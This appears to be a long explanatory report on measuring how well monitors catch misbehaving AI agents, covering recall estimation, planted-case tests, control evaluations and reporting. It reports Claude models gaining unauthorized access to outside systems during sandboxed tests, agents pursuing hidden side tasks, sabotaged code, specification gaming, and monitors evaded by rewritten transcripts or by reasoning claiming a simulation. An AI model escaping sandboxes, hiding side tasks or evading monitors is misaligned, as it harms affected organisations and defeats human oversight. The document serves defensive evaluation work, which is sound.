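estimated prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

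Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for use in medical screening. Dividing the number of bad transcripts the monitor caught by the estimated total then gives an estimate of its recall.

Choi and colleagues tested whether this approach needed fewer human labels than direct random auditing to estimate accuracy with equal precision. Eight models judged one another's answers on two benchmarks, which made 56 pairs on each. Using the judge reduced the number of labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

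A judge that agrees with the answer key most of the time can still increase the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its judgments of GPT-5.5, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit. When most answers are correct, a judge can be highly accurate by accepting nearly all of them, even if it is not good at spotting errors. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, cut the number of labels by about 31%.

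Running the judge also costs money. For the six pairs that saved labels, the judge saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even amount, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55. Even this comparison favored the judges, because it assumed that people could calibrate them on the ideal mix of right and wrong answers without the expense of finding those answers first.

#### The correction at low prevalence

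Errors were common on these benchmarks. GPT-5.5 got about 19% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong. The correction works much less well when bad cases are rare, because even a small mistake in the estimated false-positive rate can be larger than the rate of bad cases.

Suppose the judge in the running example has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and flags 5.085% of the week's transcripts. With these exact rates, the formula gives the right answer:

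(5.085% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 0.1%, or 100 bad transcripts

But the company has to measure the false-positive rate. If it tests the judge on 1,000 harmless transcripts, it should expect 50 false alarms, but could easily see 43 or 57. The formula gives about 920 bad transcripts if it sees 43, and about −730 if it sees 57. Reporting the negative result as zero would only hide the problem.

Applying Choi and colleagues' efficiency formula to this judge gives a ratio of about 0.015, so calibrating the judge takes about 66 times as many human labels as a direct audit. To estimate the week's total with a standard deviation of 50, a direct audit would take about 4,000 reviews, while calibrating the judge would take about 260,000, more than twice the week's output.

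A company with a second model would do better to use that model's scores to form strata for sampling. The estimate would then require no assumption about the model's error rates, and a bad model would waste some reviews without biasing the estimate.

### Errors in human labels

The calculations so far also assume that reviewers recognize every bad transcript they read and never call a harmless one bad. When bad transcripts are rare, even a low rate of false alarms by reviewers can greatly inflate the estimate. If staff wrongly call one harmless transcript in 1,000 bad, then 3,000 checks of the unflagged pool will produce about three false alarms alongside an average of 1.2 real misses. The company would estimate about 140 misses instead of 40. This is easy to fix, because someone can carefully recheck the four or so transcripts that staff called bad.

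Misses by reviewers are harder to correct for, since nobody knows which of the 3,000 transcripts to reread. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest dividing the upper bound on misses by the share of bad transcripts that reviewers recognize, for which the company needs only a minimum. Their formula for this case gives a bound of 99 misses with perfect labels. If reviewers recognize at least 80% of bad transcripts, the bound rises to 124. The same reviewers would have confirmed only about 48 of the monitor's 60 catches. If all 48 are genuine, recall is at least 48 ÷ (48 + 124), or 28%.

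The correction depends on the 80% figure, which the company has to estimate. A balanced test would probably overestimate it because of the low-prevalence effect.

### Estimating the total from two detectors

Ecologists use capture-recapture to count animals they cannot see all at once. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch. If 60% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 60% of all the fish.

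A company can apply the same reasoning to two detectors that search the same transcripts:

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) ÷ found by both

In the running example, the monitor finds 60 bad transcripts, the simple rule finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimate is 60 × 20 ÷ 12 = 100, which is the true total. Staff had to read only the transcripts that the two methods selected, about 950, whereas they would have to read 3,000 from the unflagged pool to get even a weak bound. The overlap would usually vary by chance between 10 and 14, which would give estimates between 86 and 120.

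This method is usually unreliable because it assumes that the rule is as likely to find a bad transcript that the monitor missed as one that the monitor caught. The assumption holds in the example, where the rule finds 12 of the monitor's 60 catches and 8 of its 40 misses, or 20% of each. But the company can observe only the first percentage. To measure the second directly, it would need a random sample of the misses.

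In practice, two detectors will often find the same obvious cases and miss the same subtle ones. Suppose that half of the 100 bad transcripts are blatant and the other half are well hidden:

| | Blatant | Hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Monitor finds | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Rule finds | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Both find | about 17.5 | about 0.5 | about 18 |

The two detectors are independent within each column, but the estimated total is 60 × 20 ÷ 18, or about 67. The two lists together contain 62 bad transcripts, so the company would conclude that only about 5 escaped both detectors, when 38 did. Transcripts in which an agent hid its misbehavior so well that neither detector could ever find it would not affect the estimate.

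Two detectors that look for different things can cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If the monitor and the rule had only 4 catches in common, the estimate would be 300. Capture-recapture is a reasonable way to get a rough figure, but it cannot replace a check of the transcripts that neither method selected, because the proof about flagged sets also applies to the two lists combined.

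The surest way to make the two detectors independent is to use a random audit as one of them, because a blatant case is then no more likely to be sampled than a subtle one. The share of the audit's bad transcripts that the monitor also flagged is a fair estimate of the monitor's recall. The difficulty is again that bad transcripts are rare. In the running example, a year of weekly audits would find about 26. If the monitor had flagged 16 of them, its estimated recall would be 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 80%.

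### Checks on Anthropic's model scorers

Companies have begun to check what their monitors miss, though they rarely publish enough detail for anyone to calculate a bound on how much they missed. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report addressed the concern that a Claude model might cover for another Claude model it grades or monitors. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts in key settings, including the monitoring of reinforcement learning. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts by random sampling, string searches or other methods that did not depend on the models' scores. They saw few important misses and no signs of deliberate tampering.

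The researchers were right to choose transcripts independently of the scores, but this probably produced little evidence. If they spent 30 hours at 20 minutes per transcript, they read 90. If a third of those were chosen at random and all were clean, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 10% on the miss rate. String searches can find misses that random sampling would be unlikely to find, but their results cannot be used to bound the miss rate because each transcript's chance of selection is unknown.

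Outside reviewers can also find misses. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and noted some low-severity misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught. METR took this as a sign that similar behavior might remain undetected.

### The search for internet incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had escaped a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be isolated. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model gained unauthorized access to another organization's real systems.

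A random audit would have been a poor way to find the six bad runs among the 141,006. Staff would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance of including even one bad one.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its staff came across the transcripts while gathering material for METR. In its September assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic explained that the July scan had relied on an agentic search, partly because the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The scan missed the January incident because its transcript was never in the pool, so even a perfect monitor, or a random check of all 141,006 runs, would have missed it.

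Anthropic then widened the pool to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four again is encouraging but weak evidence about recall. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, finding them would show only that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents, at 95% confidence. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. Checking discarded transcripts by hand would not have helped much either. The first stage discarded roughly 472 million transcripts, and ruling out ten missed incidents among them would take about 122 million checks that all found nothing.

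The better argument for the first stage is that an attack on a real system over the internet should usually leave an address in the transcript. The second stage is harder to vouch for because it depends on Claude's judgment of what happened. In a separate test, Anthropic found that its new offline monitors, which read the agent's reasoning, would have missed the most worrying of the four incidents. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the incident as harming nobody. A second monitor that read the same reasoning could easily make the same mistake. If it did, agreement between the two would not be evidence that they had found everything.

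Such delays also affect when outsiders learn of an incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) pointed out that legal duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows about them. In this case, Anthropic did not know for about seven months.

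## Testing with planted cases

In the running example, weekly random audits find about 26 bad transcripts a year, too few to estimate the monitor's recall precisely. A company that needs more can make its own, plant them, and count how many the monitor and its reviewers catch. If they catch 60 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for recall on planted cases is about 50% to 70%. Finding 100 real cases by random audit would take about 100,000 reviews, or nearly four years.

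Knowing the truth in advance also lets evaluators recognize a complete failure. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a test on artificial financial audit files, 20 of them clean and 100 with one planted error each. The files with errors were statistically indistinguishable from the clean ones. Someone without a list of the errors could have mistaken the same result for a good one.

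The drawback of a planted test is that it measures recall on cases the company made up, when the company wants to know recall on the cases its agents will produce. Most of the work in a planted test goes into making the planted cases resemble the real ones.

### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have tested their security staff this way for decades. Threat image projection software adds prerecorded images of weapons and other prohibited items to X-ray images of real luggage, then records whether the screener spots them. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the machines would log each screener's responses so that US aviation officials could judge how well security teams performed. Because the bags are real and the screener does not know when a false threat is coming, the log shows roughly how screeners perform in normal work.

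But the false threats have to look real. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes a plan to check this by comparing screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on real and projected threats. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger) notes that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the method. A company can similarly compare the monitor's scores on real incidents with its scores on planted versions of them. Known incidents are also useful test cases, like the four that Anthropic found again when it searched 481 million transcripts.

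Judging one screener takes a lot of data. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results, using a large library of representative threats, and allowing for factors that affect difficulty, such as how cluttered the bag is.

Projecting false threats also makes targets more common, which tends to improve detection. This helps in an airport, but it would distort a test of how well people review transcripts in a normal week. If a company hid 20 planted cases in its random audit of 500 transcripts, the share of bad transcripts would rise from 0.1% to about 4%. Adding a few planted cases to the monitor's own queue, where 12% of transcripts are already bad, would not change the share much.

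### Designing the test

A company can run a planted test in six steps:

1. **Define the behavior.** Write down what makes a transcript bad, including whether an agent that plans a harmful action and then abandons it counts. Check every planted case against the definition.
2. **Produce varied cases.** Vary the task, the agent, the length of the run, the severity of the harm and the way of making the case.
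3. **Match the cases to real traffic.** Use tasks, tools and logging from ordinary work, and make harmless transcripts by the same process as the bad ones.
4. **Set the threshold on harmless traffic.** Choose it to fit the review budget before scoring any planted case.
5. **Insert the cases unseen.** Remove anything that would reveal a planted case to the monitor, the filter or the reviewers. Someone outside the review team should keep the list, so that a planted case does not set off a real emergency response.
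6. **Follow each case to the human decision.** Record where in the pipeline each missed case was lost.

Suppose the monitor flags 80 of 100 planted cases, a filter keeps 70 of those, and reviewers recognize 63. The detection rate is 63%, but a company that measured only the first stage would report 80%. A company that measured every stage would also learn that better reviewers could catch at most 7 more cases, while a better monitor might flag up to 20 more.

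Planted cases take up review time too. If the company inserted all 100 in one week and 60 ranked in the top 500, they would push 60 real transcripts out of the queue. Planting five a week for 20 weeks would displace only about three a week. The company could instead score the planted cases separately and count those that score above the week's cutoff, but this would not test the reviewers.

The variety of planted cases matters more than their number. Suppose the 100 planted cases are 20 versions each of five scenarios, and the monitor catches every version of three scenarios and none of the other two. Its catch rate is 60%, but the company has effectively observed three successes in five attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate on new scenarios is therefore about 15% to 95%, rather than the 50% to 70% that 100 independent cases would give.

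### Bad cases that look different for the wrong reason

Drawing bad and harmless cases from different sources can ruin a test. Debsarkar and Nahata (2026), in *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, studied a standard dataset for testing whether monitors can spot sabotaged code. People wrote the honest programs and language models wrote the sabotaged ones, so a method could score well just by detecting whether a person or a model wrote each program. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs had an AUROC of 0.81 and beat 20 of 24 language-model monitors, whose median was 0.61. A second classifier used only the problem's difficulty, the length of its description and its number of tests, without any of the code, and it also beat 20 of the monitors.

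Unlike the monitors, the classifiers had learned from labeled examples in the dataset, and Debsarkar and Nahata do not show that any monitor relied on the same shortcuts. Even so, a good score on this dataset is weak evidence that a monitor can detect sabotage.

Having the same author write both the honest and the sabotaged programs helped only partly. On 99 problems, the word counter's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.75 when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote both versions. It fell further, to 0.69, on nearly the same problems when the requests for honest and sabotaged code also had almost the same wording. Tests of agents may have the same weakness, since character count alone separated good from bad cases in four of the five agent settings the researchers checked.

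Some of the planted sabotage cases were not actually sabotage. In the standard test set, 24 of 172 supposedly sabotaged programs failed validity checks. Similar errors distorted a comparison between sabotage by older models and by Sonnet 5. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest programs, a monitor seemed to catch 77% of the older models' sabotage but only 37% of Sonnet 5's. Among problems where both sabotaged programs passed the checks, it caught 78% and 61%. A company that skipped the checks could have concluded that its monitor was failing against the newer model, when the apparent gap was mostly due to invalid test cases.

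Debsarkar and Nahata recommend reporting simple baselines, such as word counts and length, beside every monitor's score. If a simple baseline does much better on planted cases than on real misbehavior, the planted cases are probably too easy to recognize.

### Running the baselines on the same cases

The random floor can be calculated without an experiment because it equals the budget share, which is 0.5% in the running example. Using the result of a single random draw instead can distort the comparison. In Chally and Jenish's test, random auditing was expected to catch about 1.3% of attacks, but the draw caught 7 of 150, or 4.7%. The monitor's advantage was about 8 percentage points over the expected rate, but would have been less than 5 points over the rate from that draw.

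The simple rule is almost as easy to test, because the company just applies the frozen rule to the same traffic. Testing human triage takes more thought, because in a normal week staff would come across only two or three of 100 planted cases, too few to measure how well they spot them. The company can instead plant cases in a short list, under the conditions for human readers described earlier. If staff catch 80% of these, their expected recall on the whole week is only 2%, because they skim so little of it.

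The table gives invented results for 100 planted cases in the running example, beside the results for the 100 real ones.

| Method | Planted cases caught | Real cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 80 | 60 |
| Simple rule | 40 | 20 |
| Human triage (expected) | 2 | 2 |
| Random audit (expected) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Here the planted cases are more blatant than the real ones, which makes both the monitor and the rule look better than they are. The effect is larger for the rule, so the monitor's lead shrinks from three times to two. Planted cases written by the model that runs the monitor could instead widen the lead. A real company would not have the figures in the last column, so it should not assume that a ratio from planted cases holds for live traffic.

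When the company tests two methods on the same cases, it can also calculate a confidence interval for the difference between them, which is often narrower than the separate intervals suggest. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) compared a monitor that uses a model's internal activity with a simpler baseline that uses only observable information. On 762 new requests, at thresholds intended to allow 5% false positives, the monitor caught 70.7% of the bad cases and the baseline caught 62.3%. The difference was 8.3 points, with a 95% interval of 4.9 to 11.7. At thresholds intended to allow 10% false positives, the difference was 3.4 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 6.2.

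When the intended false-positive rate was 5%, the actual rate was 2.1% for the full monitor and 3.3% for the baseline, so the full monitor caught more with fewer false alarms. If the full monitor's rate had been higher than the baseline's, part of its lead could have come from flagging more. A company should therefore report the actual rate at each threshold, not just the intended rate.

### Thresholds and visible reasoning in METR's prototype

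In January 2026, METR published early results from SHUSHCAST, a prototype that tests whether monitors can catch an agent doing something other than its main task. It pairs six main tasks, such as looking up an election result or completing a machine-learning exercise, with nine side tasks, such as copying a line of text or solving a math puzzle. The agent receives both tasks, but the monitor is given only the main task and the transcript, and it estimates the probability that the agent was pursuing something else.

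METR set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent had only a main task. The table gives catch rates averaged across monitors for runs in which the agent completed the side task. METR corrected these figures in July 2026.

| Agent | Reasoning hidden from the monitor | Reasoning visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

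Seeing the reasoning helped the monitors much more with GPT-5 than with Claude, but the two results are not directly comparable because the monitors saw GPT-5's full reasoning and only summaries of Claude's, and the sets of runs differed. METR originally reported that visible reasoning raised the catch rate for GPT-5 by more than 50 percentage points, but the corrected gain is 28.

These rates are far above the 5% expected by chance. METR did not report results for a simple rule or human readers on the same runs. In the running example, 500 blind reviews of flags from a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate would find about five bad transcripts at 52% recall and about eight at 80%, compared with 20 for the simple rule. Access to the reasoning could still be more useful than this suggests if it helped the monitor rank the worst cases first.

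The thresholds were uncertain because only about six of the 120 innocent runs determined where a 5% threshold fell. When METR ignored this source of error, its confidence intervals were up to about 10 percentage points wide. Accounting for it widened some to about 50 points. A company with live traffic can avoid most of this problem. Nearly all its transcripts are harmless, so it can take a recent week of transcripts and set the threshold at the score of the 500th most suspicious one, without labeling any.

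METR also cautions that it had not optimized the agents for the test and that few of them used interesting strategies to hide the side task. As with the prompted cases in MALT, a high catch rate may partly reflect how obvious the cases were. In some side tasks, by contrast, the agent could do almost all the work without leaving evidence in the transcript. A designer should decide in advance whether a careful reader could recognize each planted case from the record, because a case that such a reader would miss measures the limits of the record rather than the quality of the monitor.

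### Misses and false alarms in AutoMonitor-Bench

METR's six tasks are a narrow base for general conclusions. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, built a much larger test of 3,010 cases, half of them bad and half harmless. Each bad response has a harmless partner that answers the same task, so a monitor cannot do well just by recognizing which tasks tend to go wrong. The benchmark covers three kinds of misbehavior:

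- safety and permission violations, such as insecure code
- sycophancy and bias, as when a model abandons a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one
- specification gaming, or satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose

The researchers measured miss rates (1 minus recall) and false-alarm rates (false-positive rates). Across 22 models, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54).

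Changing the prompt often moved a monitor along this trade-off. The table shows how two models performed when Yang and colleagues asked them for a plain verdict, asked them to quote evidence, or gave them labeled examples first. The last column applies the rates to the running example, assuming staff read 500 flags in random order.

| Model and prompt | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Bad transcripts found in 500 reviews |
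|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, plain verdict | 36% | 32% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, quoted evidence | 25% | 50% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, labeled examples | 18% | 48% | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, plain verdict | 17% | 41% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, quoted evidence | 13% | 53% | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, labeled examples | 22% | 35% | 1.1 |

Labeled examples halved GPT-4o mini's miss rate, but with a fixed review budget they would have made it slightly worse at finding bad transcripts. None of these setups would find much more than one bad transcript a week, about twice as many as a random audit. The calculation is pessimistic because the benchmark's harmless cases closely resemble its bad ones, and ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms. The models are also older and cheaper, and they gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which staff could not use to rank cases.

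The overall rates average over large differences between kinds of misbehavior. With a plain verdict, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of safety violations but 33% of sycophancy cases. A company could therefore raise its overall catch rate just by planting more safety violations. It should report the catch rate for each kind separately, or weight the rates by each kind's expected frequency and harm.

Training a monitor on one kind of case did not reliably help with another. After training on insecure code, a small Qwen model's miss rate on similar cases fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms, but it missed 86% of the specification gaming in code. After training on all three kinds, with more than 153,000 examples, it still missed 70% of the specification gaming in code, up from 49% before any training. A company that trains or tunes its monitor on planted cases should hold back entire kinds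 of misbehavior for the final test, not just individual transcripts.

The cases are also less natural than real misbehavior. Yang and colleagues wanted to be sure that a response was specification gaming rather than an honest mistake, so they added cues that encouraged gaming and kept only cases with a clear difference between the bad and harmless responses. This made the labels more reliable but may have left out the ambiguous cases that reviewers find hardest.

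### What four catches out of five can show

Companies' own tests can use real traffic, which public benchmarks cannot. In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic compared how often its completion-only monitor flagged internal traffic and several sets of test cases. The monitor flagged 1.2% of internal traffic and 72% of synthetic reasoning samples, which researchers had produced by prompting a model to act as if it were misaligned.

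The monitor therefore did 60 times as well as chance on these samples. If both rates applied to transcripts in the running example, the monitor would flag about 1,270 a week, and 500 blind reviews of those would find about 28 bad transcripts, somewhat more than the simple rule's 20. However, each synthetic sample was a single completion, so the rates for whole transcripts would probably differ.

The 72% also depends on the samples. On two sets of longer conversations from SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents try to complete a secret side task, the same monitor flagged 96% and 97%. Anthropic was right to publish the results separately, because an average would depend on how many cases of each kind the company made.

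Anthropic also tested the second stage of the monitor that reads both prompts and completions. Researchers took five transcripts that people had made during an internal exercise and inserted them into a day's traffic. The second stage, which removes 95% of the first stage's flags, surfaced four of the five.

This is strong evidence that the second stage does better than chance. If it kept a random 5% of flags, the probability that at least four of the five transcripts would survive is only about 1 in 33,000. But five cases are far too few to measure how much better. If *p* is the true rate at which such transcripts get through, the 95% confidence interval runs between two values:

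- At the lower limit, four or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time: 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 28%.
- At the upper limit, four or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time: 1 − *p*⁵ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 99%.

The second stage could therefore lose almost three quarters of such transcripts or almost none. If Anthropic had planted 100 independent cases and 80 had got through, the interval would have been about 71% to 87%. The calculation for the five transcripts also assumes that they were a random sample of the misbehavior that matters, which they were not.

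Multiplying 72% by 80% would also not give a valid overall detection rate, because the two figures come from different monitors and different cases. Anthropic did not run a similar test on the second stage for the completion-only monitor. The 80% leaves out the final human decision, because it counts every transcript that the pipeline surfaced, whether or not a researcher recognized it as bad.

Anthropic did not report results for a random audit, a simple rule or unaided human readers on the same cases. The expected result of a random audit is easy to calculate, but the other two results can't be worked out from the published figures. Running a keyword rule on the five transcripts and the same day's traffic would have taken little effort. If the rule had also found four of the five with the same number of reviews, the test would have shown no advantage for the second stage. A comparison with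 human readers would have needed more cases and more time.

### Opponents that try to avoid detection

The tests described so far mostly use cases that do not adapt to evade the monitor. Research on AI control studies how to use a capable AI system safely even if it tries to cause harm. In a control evaluation, one team runs the monitor and another designs test cases to evade it. Unlike ordinary measurement, the evaluation also sets a fixed limit on how much work people can audit.

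Pramod and colleagues trace the fixed audit budget to a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, in which people could review only 2% of runs, so a monitor could not succeed by flagging everything. In the running example, a 2% budget would mean 2,000 reviews a week. Staff can do only a quarter of that, so the company should repeat the evaluation at its own budget.

Difficult cases can greatly change the result. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used in production. They kept the monitor and tasks the same and changed only how they made the bad transcripts. The measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%. The highest figure was uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 37%, but even the bottom of that interval is far above 0.2%. The researchers made little progress for several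 weeks, and if they had stopped then, they could have reported that the monitor caught at least 99.5% of attacks.

A catch rate on fixed cases can therefore overstate how well a monitor would do against an adaptive opponent. In a test of the monitor it uses during training, Anthropic had a model rewrite transcripts that the monitor reliably detected. After one attempt, the monitor still detected all the tested behaviors often enough to count them as severe issues. After repeated attempts, about 40% fell below that level. Anthropic considers the test with repeated attempts unrealistically adversarial because it does not train its models against this monitor.

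That objection points to a general difficulty in interpreting control evaluations. A company can dismiss a high miss rate as unrealistic if the test cases are extremely hard, but if they are easier, it cannot be confident that real attacks would be no harder. Both kinds are stand-ins for behavior the company has not yet seen. Artificial cases can also contain accidental clues, such as an agent mentioning a "side task" that appears nowhere in its visible instructions, which may make the monitor look better than it is. Griffin and colleagues give examples of such artifacts both raising and lowering the miss rate.

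They argue that anyone who uses planted cases as evidence about deployment should therefore explain why those cases are a good guide to real misbehavior. In the running example, catching 80 of 100 planted cases would not by itself justify a claim of 80% recall. The company might support the claim by showing that the monitor scores real incidents and planted copies of them similarly, and that its catch rate stays about the same when a new team makes the cases in a different way. If the rate fell to 50% with the new cases, the company should publish both figures, because it would have no good reason to treat 80% as the monitor's performance on live traffic.

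## Writing an efficacy report that others can check

Readers of an efficacy report need enough detail to redo the main comparison and to judge whether it still holds for the company's current traffic. Without that detail, outsiders can't check the result, even if the company tested its monitor carefully.

### Comparing two methods on the same cases

In the running example, the monitor catches 80 of the 100 planted cases and the simple rule catches 40. To see how much of that gap could be luck, a reader needs to know which cases each method caught:

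| | Rule catches it | Rule misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor catches it | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Monitor misses it | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The 44 cases on which the methods agree cannot show which is better, so a paired test, McNemar's test, uses only the other 56. If the methods were equally good, the monitor and the rule would be equally likely to do better on each of these cases. A split at least as uneven as 48 to 8 would then happen about once in 21 million tests, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

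The test shows that there is a difference, and an interval shows how large it might be. With *b* cases found only by the monitor, *c* found only by the rule, and *n* cases in total:

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n* = √(56 − 16) ÷ 100 = 6.3 percentage points

The difference is 40 points, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 28 to 52.

A paired bootstrap gets nearly the same interval by simulation:

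1. Draw 100 cases at random from the 100 planted cases, returning each one before the next draw. Some cases will come up twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Count how many of the drawn cases each method caught, and subtract.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Each bootstrap draw has to keep the two methods' results on a case together. The bootstrap takes more computing than the formula, but it also works for measures that have no simple formula, such as the share of potential harm found.

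#### Why separate intervals mislead

Many developers instead report an interval for each method and check whether the two overlap. This can hide a real improvement. Suppose a new monitor catches 88 of the planted cases, including 10 that the old monitor missed, and misses 2 that the old one caught. The paired interval for the difference is about 1 to 15 points, and a split as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen by luck only about 4% of the time. But the separate intervals, about 71% to 87% for the old monitor and 80% to 93% for the new one, overlap, so a reader who compared them might conclude that the new monitor is no better.

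Pairing helps here because the two monitors mostly catch the same cases, so their scores rise and fall together with the difficulty of the test. Pairing makes no difference to the comparison with the rule, because the rule catches 40% of the cases the monitor catches and 40% of the cases it misses. When two methods tend to catch different cases, treating their results as independent samples makes the interval too narrow.

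#### The same comparison on real traffic

On real traffic, the company does not know how many bad transcripts both methods missed. It can still compare how many each caught, because that requires labels only for the transcripts that at least one method selected, about 950 in the running example. Of the bad ones, 48 were on the monitor's list alone and 8 on the rule's alone, so the monitor caught 40 more. The interval for this difference is about 25 to 55, slightly wider than for the planted cases because the number of bad transcripts also varies from week to week. The monitor caught 3 times as many bad transcripts as the rule, with an interval of about 2.0 to 4.6 for the ratio.

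### Results that look more certain than they are

Related cases make the interval for a difference too narrow, just as they do for a single catch rate. With five near-identical versions of each of 20 scenarios, the correct interval would be roughly 12 to 68 points instead of 28 to 52. A bootstrap can allow for this by drawing whole scenarios instead of single cases. Griffin and colleagues resampled their 30 tasks, the transcripts produced for each task, and the monitor's repeated verdicts on each transcript. They included the verdicts because a language model can judge the same transcript differently on two readings. Real transcripts can be related too, for example when one faulty instruction causes 30 agents to make the same mistake.

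Testing several thresholds or budgets makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. If a company makes ten unrelated comparisons between equally good methods, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The simplest remedy is to name one main comparison before the test. Otherwise, the company can widen every interval. With ten comparisons, the interval of 28 to 52 becomes about 22 to 58. This much widening is stricter than necessary for neighboring thresholds, because their results are closely related.

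Repeated tuning on the test cases is harder for outside readers to detect, and confidence intervals don't correct for it. If 20 prompts all have a true recall of 80% and their results vary independently, the highest-scoring prompt will typically score about 87% on 100 cases. The report should therefore state how many versions the company tried.

### The report in order

An efficacy report is easiest to follow if it starts with the decision, then describes the test, and then gives the results. The table follows this order for the running example and adds a few invented details. Each planted case comes from a different scenario.

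| Part | Running example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to keep the monitor or use a simple rule instead |
| Population and coverage | All 100,000 transcripts logged in one week. Agent runs that left no log are not covered, and their number is unknown. |
| Unit | One transcript, the record of one agent run |
| Review budget | 500 full reviews a week, or about 167 hours |
| Baselines | Random audit: expected result for 500 reviews. Simple rule: live credentials and a failed test, longest transcripts first; tuned on the monitor's development data and frozen before the test. Human triage: two-minute skims, with full reviews of suspicious transcripts, in the same 167 hours. |
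| Real traffic: results at budget | Monitor 60 bad transcripts, rule 20, triage 2 (expected), random audit 0.5 (expected). Monitor minus rule: 40 (95% interval 25 to 55). Monitor's precision: 12% (9% to 15%). |
| Real traffic: estimated misses | Staff found 1 bad transcript in 3,000 random checks of the unflagged pool. Estimated misses: 33, and at most 155 at 95% confidence. Estimated recall: 64%, and at least 28%. |
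| Planted cases: results by stage | The monitor selected 80 of 100, a filter kept 70, and reviewers recognized 63 (53 to 72). The rule selected 40. Monitor minus rule at selection: 40 points (28 to 52). |
| Delay | Flag within an hour of the end of a run. A person reads the transcript after three days at the median, and seven at most. |
| Costs | Running the monitor costs as much as 100 reviews a week. With 100 extra reviews, the rule would find up to 24 bad transcripts. Building the monitor cost as much as 18,000 reviews more than writing the rule. |
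| Changes since the test | The company switched its agents to a new model three weeks later. It has rerun the planted cases but not the comparison on real traffic. |

Real traffic and planted cases have separate rows because their results measure different things. Averaging the estimated recall of 64% on real traffic with the 80% of planted cases selected would give a figure that doesn't describe performance on either.

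The monitor's 40-point lead over the rule applies only to selection. If the rule's 40 cases went straight to reviewers, and they recognized 90% of them, as they did with the monitor's cases, the final scores would be 63 for the monitor and 36 for the rule. The lead would shrink to 27 points, mostly because the monitor's filter discarded ten cases.

The planted cases can also be used to correct the estimated number of misses for reviewer error. If reviewers recognize 90% of real bad transcripts, as they did with the planted ones, the upper limit on misses rises from 155 to 172 and the minimum recall falls from 28% to 26%.

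#### Coverage, stages, delay and dates

A recall figure applies only to the traffic the monitor reads. If the monitor reads 80% of a company's transcripts and misbehavior is equally common in the rest, a recall of 60% on the transcripts it reads is a recall of 48% across the company.

Coverage can be hard to establish even with inside access to a company. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work at OpenAI by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. They had access to the company's code and monitor prompts, and interviewed about a dozen staff. One of their main tasks was to estimate what fraction of the agents' activity the company monitored.

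Their account also shows why an efficacy report needs dates. They examined the monitoring system as it stood up to July 21, 2026, and did not evaluate changes that OpenAI was already making. The account appeared on October 22, so it described the system as it had been three months earlier.

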